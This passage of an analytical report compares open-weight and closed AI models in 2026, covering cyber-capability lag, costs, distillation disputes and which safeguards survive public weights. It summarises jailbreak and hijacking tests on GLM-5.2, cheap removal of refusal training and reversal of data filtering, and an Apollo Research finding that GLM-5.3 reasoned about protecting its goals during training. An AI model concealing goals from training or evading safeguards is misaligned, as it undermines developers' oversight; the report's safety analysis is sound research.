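AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, points to the second explanation. GLM-5.2 was comparable in technical skill to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but it solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It often got through the first stages of an attack and then failed to build on them.

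The lag also says something about the length of task that each kind of model can manage. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that closed models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months. On that trend, a lag of four months corresponds to a factor of

2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8

and a lag of seven months to a factor of about 2.8. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open ones. The true ratio may be higher, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend.

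Comparisons can also greatly understate a model's ability if they set a low limit on how much text it may generate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, which put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

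Open-weight models cost less to run. At the developers' list prices, a network attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Someone with a fixed budget could run many more attempts with an open-weight model, which would partly offset its lower reliability.

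AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It warned in July that its estimate of the lag was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had seen.

GLM-5.3 also made a large jump in August after further post-training, but Barry still found it six to seven months behind. His figure comes from a cyber version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this index merges about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build a working attack. Mythos Preview had advanced most clearly in that skill. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the lag did not necessarily grow between July and October.

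### Developers' own scores

Z.ai's launch figures for GLM-5.3 show that the measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the benchmark. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares them with the scores for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym. It was far behind at building attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench and completing 130 attacks to Mythos 5's 247 on ExploitGym.

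A developer's own scores can be accurate. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. A bigger risk than inflated scores is that a company chooses to report the benchmarks on which its model does well.

Small differences in setup can matter as much. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with eight-bit weights, as Z.ai appears to do. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

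Most estimates also assume access to the largest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 Mozilla report that found a lag of about 4.4 months. But the lag is longer for someone limited to one machine, since the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the general index Mozilla used, and the best one for a single processor scored 23 points below.

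### Closed models that nobody outside can use yet

All these estimates count from the day a closed model becomes public, when its developer may already have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They calculate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the related Mythos model in mid-February 2026.

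Such delays can add a lot to the lag. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December 2026 with a score that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. If Fable 5 had already waited 114 days, Ergo's lag from the end of training would be

175 + 114 = 289 days, or about nine and a half months

The better starting point for measuring the lag depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model only cares about what it can use, so it should count from the public release date. Someone who wants to know how long a dangerous ability takes to spread after it first exists should count from the end of training, though that date is usually secret.

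### Is the gap closing?

On general public tests, the lag has risen and fallen since 2024 without a clear trend. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time to measure how far each major open-weight model was behind closed models on the day its weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
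| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the five, at two months, but Llama's lag in 2024 was not much longer. These figures are lower than the average lag over time, since each model is closest to the frontier on its release day.

Cloutier and colleagues make the best-known case that the gap is closing. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match each era's first closed model. An updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that this lag halves with each era.

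Three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on the choice of models. GPT-5.2 came out only weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which makes the improvement from 8.5 months look smaller.

The choice of tests can reverse the result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On these, neither the same updated DeepSeek-R1 nor any other open-weight model had caught up with o1 after 11 months.

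Mozilla's figures also suggest that the gap is closing. They are based on data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted curves seem like weak evidence for that forecast, and Mozilla's technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

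There is some evidence that the gap is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers only five months. The gap in points barely changed, from about 7 to 8. The pattern is clearer in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, where the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards, on both public and private tests. That comparison does not include the open-weight models from the second half of 2026.

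AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. This is the best evidence that the gap is narrowing on those tasks, because the same institute tested both groups of models. AISI's estimates end with GLM-5.2, before the public had any open-weight model to compare with the newest closed ones.

A constant lag in months becomes a larger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster. Bogaart and colleagues note that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, so a lag of three or four months represents more points than it did before.

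Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, widened the gap in points. It set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend. On the Artificial Analysis index it scored 368, which is 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's lag is still 93 days, because it runs from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached 337. An open-weight model would have to score 368 by about 10 February 2027 to match Fable 5.2 with the same lag.

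## How do capabilities spread after a release, and who benefits?

Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a company that has downloaded the weights and runs the model for them. A model's abilities also spread when people compress or retrain it, and when other developers reuse its published methods. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can spread the abilities of closed models too. Hardware largely determines which of these routes people can use, because the best open-weight models need a data-centre server to run.

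### Downloads and hosting

In early September 2026, soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, listed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. Probably far fewer people were running the model. At eight bits per parameter, that many complete copies would total about 309 million GB, so many of the downloads were probably partial or automated. The count also leaves out people who use the model through a hosting company, which can download the weights once and serve thousands of customers. Tse and colleagues note that the real-world spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track, even for their developers.

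Downloads are a better guide to which developers are gaining ground. TASS's *China surpasses US in market for open-source AI models* relays a Financial Times report on a study by MIT and Hugging Face. New Chinese open models made up 17% of downloads in the year to November 2025, and American ones 15.8%. Chinese developers had never led before. The margin is small, and a download of a tiny model counts as much as a download of a very large one.

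Hosting reaches people who could never run the weights themselves. By June 2026 nine companies were offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, according to Goniomma's *Open weights close in on the frontier* (2026), a small blog. They charged roughly $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $25 to $30. For a task that involves reading a million tokens and writing 100,000, the cost is

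GLM-5.2: 1 × $1.40 + 0.1 × $4.40 = $1.84

Claude Opus: 1 × $5 + 0.1 × $25 = $7.50

The saving is usually smaller in practice because GLM-5.2 tends to write a lot. It produced about 43,000 tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index, far more than rival open models. In the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much as Claude Opus 4.6.

Z.ai charges the same prices for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. American companies such as Baseten also host the model, so customers can use this Chinese model without sending any text to China.

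### Compressed and retrained copies

By early September, people had uploaded 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3 to Hugging Face but only three fine-tuned versions. Quantizing, which compresses a model, takes much less hardware than fine-tuning, and few people can afford to fine-tune a model this large.

Smaller models are easier to change, and a large model can help improve them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1, which is far too big for a gaming card, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 33 billion parameters. This version scored 62% on the science test GPQA Diamond, where Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. In May DeepSeek did the same with an updated R1 and a Qwen model of only 8 billion parameters, which reached 61%. These scores come from an Epoch AI dataset on what people can run at home.

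### What fits on which machine

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At eight bits, or one byte each, its weights take up

753 billion × 1 byte = 753 GB

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card when Epoch AI did its study in August 2025, has 32 GB of memory. Holding the weights alone would take 24 of these cards. In the table, a server means a machine with eight 80 GB data-centre processors, or 640 GB of memory.

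| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Three servers |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB | One server |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 160 GB | Three of a server's eight processors |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 32 billion | 32 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card |
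| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | A good laptop |

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, in August 2026. According to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), it uses only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token. This makes it fast, but all the parameters still have to be in memory, so even this smaller model is too big for a gaming graphics card.

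The card also needs room for the text it is processing and for the software. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens, 2 GB for software and 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than the exact four bits. This gives

(32 − 7 − 2) ÷ 0.54 ≈ 43

so the largest model that fits has roughly 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens before they answer. The text then takes up about 16 GB, and the limit falls to about 26 billion. People can get around these limits by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory or by compressing it further, but the model then runs more slowly or makes more mistakes.

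Epoch AI compared trend lines for the best models that would fit on a gaming card and the best models of any kind. The gaming-card models lagged by an average of 6 to 7 months on two exam-style tests and a general index, and by 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

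Small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI thinks the true lag may be somewhat longer than estimated. The lag may also be longer for work as an agent, which exam questions don't test. The estimate is more than a year old, and Mozilla's figures from September 2026 still show models that run on a single processor far behind the best models.

A person with a good gaming computer can therefore run a model that answers exam questions about as well as the best models from roughly a year earlier. A company or university department with one server can run GLM-5.3 in compressed form, or use two servers for the eight-bit version. Anyone else can rent it for a few dollars, but the host can monitor their use and cut them off.

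### Borrowing published methods

A developer can learn from a rival's technical report without using its weights. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves computation on long texts. Z.ai could start with a design it knew would work, and it adapted its model with about 2% as much training as DeepSeek had used.

*GLM-5* describes two other ideas that Z.ai took from DeepSeek. One is a compact way for the model to store its record of earlier tokens. When Z.ai's researchers first tried it, their model did worse than with an older design, and they had to change their training method to close the gap. In the other, a small extra part of the model drafts several tokens at once for the main model to check. The more drafted tokens the main model accepts, the faster it generates text. Z.ai changed how it trains this part, and in its own test GLM-5 accepted an average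 of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Copying a published method therefore takes skill, and the borrower may improve it.

Borrowed technology used to flow mostly from America to China. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI, then eight months old, topped a ranking of open models with a system that used technology from Meta's LLaMA. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said the company had trained the model from scratch with its own data and algorithms. Industry insiders quoted in The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* said China was at least a year behind America in generative AI, and one investor estimated the gap at two to three years.

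### How distillation works

A developer can distill a closed model if it can buy or otherwise obtain answers from it:

1. The developer collects questions that its own model finds difficult.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final result.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

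The last step is ordinary supervised training, as with Flan-T5, except that a teacher model generated the answers. When Z.ai distilled earlier versions of GLM-5 into the final one, it could compare the probabilities that the teacher and student models gave to each token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, which contains less information than the probabilities.

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries the November 2026 findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is appealing because a team pays for a difficult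 answer once and can reuse it in training indefinitely.

According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It works best for passing selected skills to a smaller model that is cheap to run. The Chinese government encourages this use, especially in manufacturing, though its documents do not tell companies to copy American models.

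### The American accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic complained early in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made a similar accusation in April. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory that named the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai.

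The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the agencies, Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The agencies describe fake accounts, resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts that extract a model's hidden reasoning. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but do not say that the government ordered them. They also propose that American companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

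A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. A research centre at Fudan University sees the campaign as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

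The Chinese reply is partly right. Distillation is not illegal, and the agencies recognize it as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. Calling distillation standard also doesn't address the accusation of using fake accounts.

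The evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers is strong, since some of it comes from the developers' own papers. Sources disagree about how much this practice, known as distillation, has helped Chinese models catch up. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

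The second view fits GLM better. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at software engineering (66.9 against 58.0 on DeepSWE) and at finding security flaws (84.5 against 78.1 on CyberGym). Copying a teacher's answers doesn't normally make a student better than the teacher, so other training must have contributed a good deal. Ten billion copied tokens would be only 0.04% of the 28.5 trillion used to train GLM-5's base model, but well-chosen answers to hard questions can matter far more in post-training than that share suggests. To measure their effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them.

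Nathan Lambert offers other explanations in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. He thinks the main one is that Chinese companies release a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He has also heard that American data companies are selling Chinese developers practice environments for reinforcement learning, perhaps the same ones that American developers buy. He stresses that the size of this trade is very uncertain. If it is large, capabilities could spread through shared suppliers without anyone copying a model.

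### Two accounts of diffusion

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* presents Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. It took 23 months for a model roughly equal to GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, to become available, and then only to researchers Meta approved.

Cottier concluded that the main barrier was the cost of computing power, followed by the shortage of people who knew how to train such models. Google and DeepMind had the computing power and the expertise, but did not realize how useful a model like GPT-3 would be until OpenAI built one. For everyone else, progress came partly through what he calls a diffusion cascade, in which datasets, software and details of earlier models spread first and make the next model easier to build. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, saved about a month on one model by reusing GPT-3's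 published settings.

He also found that deploying a GPT-3-like model, even at the largest practical scale, would cost only about 20% as much as developing it. He therefore advised anyone who wanted to limit diffusion to focus on the development stage.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. They write performance as a function of investment:

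performance = f(investment)

Cheaper chips and better training methods have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers who spend the most stay ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) is the source of both terms and made the same argument about training data.

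Pilz and colleagues cite two rates. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition has halved every nine months. Together, these make training cheaper each year by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 24) × 2^(12 ÷ 9) ≈ 3.6

Cottier's estimates suggest a slower fall in training costs for language models. The final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The GPT-3 figure is uncertain and could be between $5 million and $33 million. At that rate of decline, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $5 million in three years. By then, its developer could spend another $100 million on a much better one.

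### How the two accounts have held up

Both predicted effects have since occurred. According to Epoch AI, the price per token for a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The best models also kept improving, and since September 2024 the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast as the top score among models without reasoning.

Pilz and colleagues also predicted that smaller developers would catch up wherever better performance stops being useful or possible. Something like this has happened on GPQA Diamond, where the best open and closed models now score almost the same, though they still differ on harder and longer tasks.

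Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers of the time, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less, and they did. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave almost no details of the model's architecture or data. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, but it scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 85% for the closed GPT-5, released a day later.

Secrecy among leading developers has slowed diffusion less than one might have expected from Cottier's study. He wrote that limiting diffusion is much easier when training is very expensive and nobody publishes the weights. Training a leading model is still very expensive, but several well-funded companies now publish their weights. The wait for an open equivalent has fallen from 23 months to between three and seven. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish many of their methods, whereas Pilz and colleagues had expected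 new training methods to spread mainly through leaks, staff changes and independent discovery.

Cheaper training cannot explain such a short lag by itself. At the rates above, costs fall by only about 30% in four months, so a developer relying on this alone would still need roughly 70% of the closed developer's budget to match its model. Lambert calls the American companies' lead in resources commanding. Published methods, distillation and the months between finishing a closed model and releasing it probably explain much of the rest.

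### Companies, languages and researchers

Companies that want low costs and control have gained the most, judging by the evidence so far. Hosts compete to sell the same model, which keeps prices down. A company that runs the weights itself also knows the model won't change without warning. Lambert reports that some AI researchers kept using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release for this reason, and that some ran it on their own clusters because it was faster there than on public hosts.

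Open weights plausibly benefit speakers of less-served languages too, but there is less evidence for this. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights make it easier to adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect, but they don't measure how often this happens or how well it works. GLM-130B did improve on what was available in Chinese, but Chinese is hardly a neglected language now. GLM-5.3 had only three fine-tuned versions in its first weeks, so smaller languages are more likely to benefit from small models that a university can afford to retrain.

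Outside safety researchers have benefited. In October 2026 Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Researchers can only find this by reading a model's full reasoning, which closed developers often hide. Such a study may not strictly need the weights, since a host that shows the full reasoning would be enough. Research on a model's internal calculations usually does need them, because an ordinary programming interface returns only text. The weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims on machines they control, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with GLM-5.2, and repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model.

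## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

System-level safeguards, such as filters and account bans, are part of the hosted service and don't apply to a downloaded model. Model-level safeguards, such as refusal training, come with the weights, but users can remove them by changing the weights. The most durable protection so far is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, though in small models even this can be undone for less than about $100.

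### Before and after the download

| Safeguard | Level | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | System | The developer can no longer apply them |
| Monitoring for misuse | System | The developer can no longer do it |
| Filters on requests and answers | System | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them |
| Watermarks added by the service | System | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to add them |
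| Fixes | Both | They reach only the people who install them |
| Refusal training | Model | It works until someone changes the weights |
| Unlearning (training a finished model to forget a subject) | Model | It works at first, but a little further training often undoes it |
| Filtering of pre-training data | Model | It lasts longest, because someone has to teach the model the missing subject |

A company that hosts GLM for customers can restore some system-level safeguards by filtering requests and banning accounts, just as Z.ai does. But as AISI points out, nobody can apply these measures to every copy. Z.ai acknowledged this limit when it announced GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

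Developers can publish filters with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable but trivial to switch off. They mostly help people who want them. Tse and colleagues add that filters prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give companies a starting point for their own protections.

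Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's refusal training cheaply. Only one person has to do it, because others can then download the altered version. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models already exist. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Losing refusal training therefore matters more for a model like GLM-5.3 than it would have for ChatGLM-6B.

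### What GLM-5.2 refused as released

Refusals still affect everyone who uses a model without modifying it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in July 2026, and the results varied widely by task.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each of which stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Even with the most effective one, the model refused most requests, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail than without a jailbreak.

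The model refused none of the ten tasks it was given from ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without additional filters, since that is what someone who downloads the weights gets. It tested the American models with their developers' filters on. The comparison fairly reflects how people use the products, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from refusal training and how much from the filters.

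According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks, as well as biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and saw no refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

The wording of the requests probably explains most of the difference between SaferAI's and CAISI's results. CAISI stated a malicious purpose in its 30 requests because many cyber tasks are legitimate without one. CAISI saw no refusals either when it used the ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse more because of a stated malicious purpose than because of the task itself. In biology, the two organizations used different questions, which may be why one saw some refusals and the other saw none.

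CAISI did not test the model through Z.ai's public API and warns that doing so might give different results, especially on safeguards. Using the API would more likely have raised the number of refusals than lowered it, because a hosted service can add filters on top of the model's own refusals.

AISI's experience also fits this explanation. Safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering. The evidence on jailbreaks is less consistent. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), very basic jailbreaks got past GLM-5.2's refusals, but CAISI found the model moderately robust. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test altered weights.

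Stricter refusals hinder computer security defenders, who need much of the same help as attackers. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. A developer that wants to serve defenders therefore can't train its model to refuse everything that resembles an attack.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an agent. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model by an automated system were more effective, and GLM-5.2 resisted fewer of them than the American models did but more than other open-weight models. This protection is more likely than refusal training to survive a download, because the person running the model benefits from keeping it.

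People can misuse closed models too. The safety research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch their hosted models for every user, as The Next Web notes.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and teaches it not to share it. Filtering the pre-training data is meant to stop the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter can work in two steps:

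1. A keyword search flags every document with at least two terms from a list. This flagged 8.42% of the pre-training documents.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the flagged ones and keeps those it considers harmless.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the strictest version, they removed every document the keyword search flagged, including many harmless ones. For a milder version, they also used the second step on the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

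They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions. The team also prepared a harder version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not lower their scores on general tests.

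The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject through fine-tuning. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier defences had given way within several hundred steps or fewer. This is a large improvement, but the amount of text is still tiny compared with pre-training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

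Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filter costs less than $100. By their estimate, one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single data-centre processor, and renting the processor for that time costs about $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. For some people, getting the text and learning the skill are bigger obstacles than the money.

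O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about the subject to the training text. This didn't help, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text made the models better at guessing the answers.

### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to do well alone but answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

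Filtering the training data removes facts about one subject but leaves the general ability to read and reason, which the model learns from all the other text. A user can therefore supply the missing facts by pasting in a document, and an agent with web access can look for one itself.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without a model, so the model may add little when the information is easy to find. This seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a long task in which the model has to find, judge and combine many pieces of information.

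The same property can be useful for a closed model. A company could filter its model's training data and then give only trusted users access to a database with the missing knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control who gives the model what information.

### Does filtering hold up in later tests?

Later experiments confirm that filtering works selectively and outlasts safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues summarize two of them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

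Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. These models are often released with open weights, and the developers of two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have already left viral data out of training. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, the filter's effect was uneven across viral families. In the largest model, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences.

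Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79. The team used 315 billion tokens to train each model, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

pre-training: 6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

recovery: 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.2% to 0.4% of pre-training

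Larger models take more compute to restore, which is encouraging, but the experiments gave conflicting results on whether they also need a larger share of their original training. That share grew with size in the protein models, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found. All of these models are far smaller than GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, so the compute needed to restore a leading model is uncertain.

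Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add a second defence to filtering the pre-training text. Between ordinary training steps, they adjust the parameters to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. With both defences, a one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to match an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

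If the factor of 20 also applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, undoing the safeguard would still cost less than $2,000. That could discourage a casual user but is unlikely to deter a well-funded group.

How well filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can give lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their filters to show why.

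Computer security may be the hardest case, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps with that needed to write and protect software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The gap is serious for GLM, which Z.ai trains above all to program and whose hacking ability has risen quickly. Removing everything useful to an attacker would probably also remove much of what Z.ai's customers pay for.

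Filtering mistakes are also hard to correct. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through, and then has to train the model again. Filtering is harder still because it has to catch dangerous material in all of the web's many languages.

### Training a model to resist changes

After training a model, a developer can try to protect it with tamper-resistant training. This aims to make the effort of removing a safeguard closer to that of retraining the model than to that of a short fine-tuning run.

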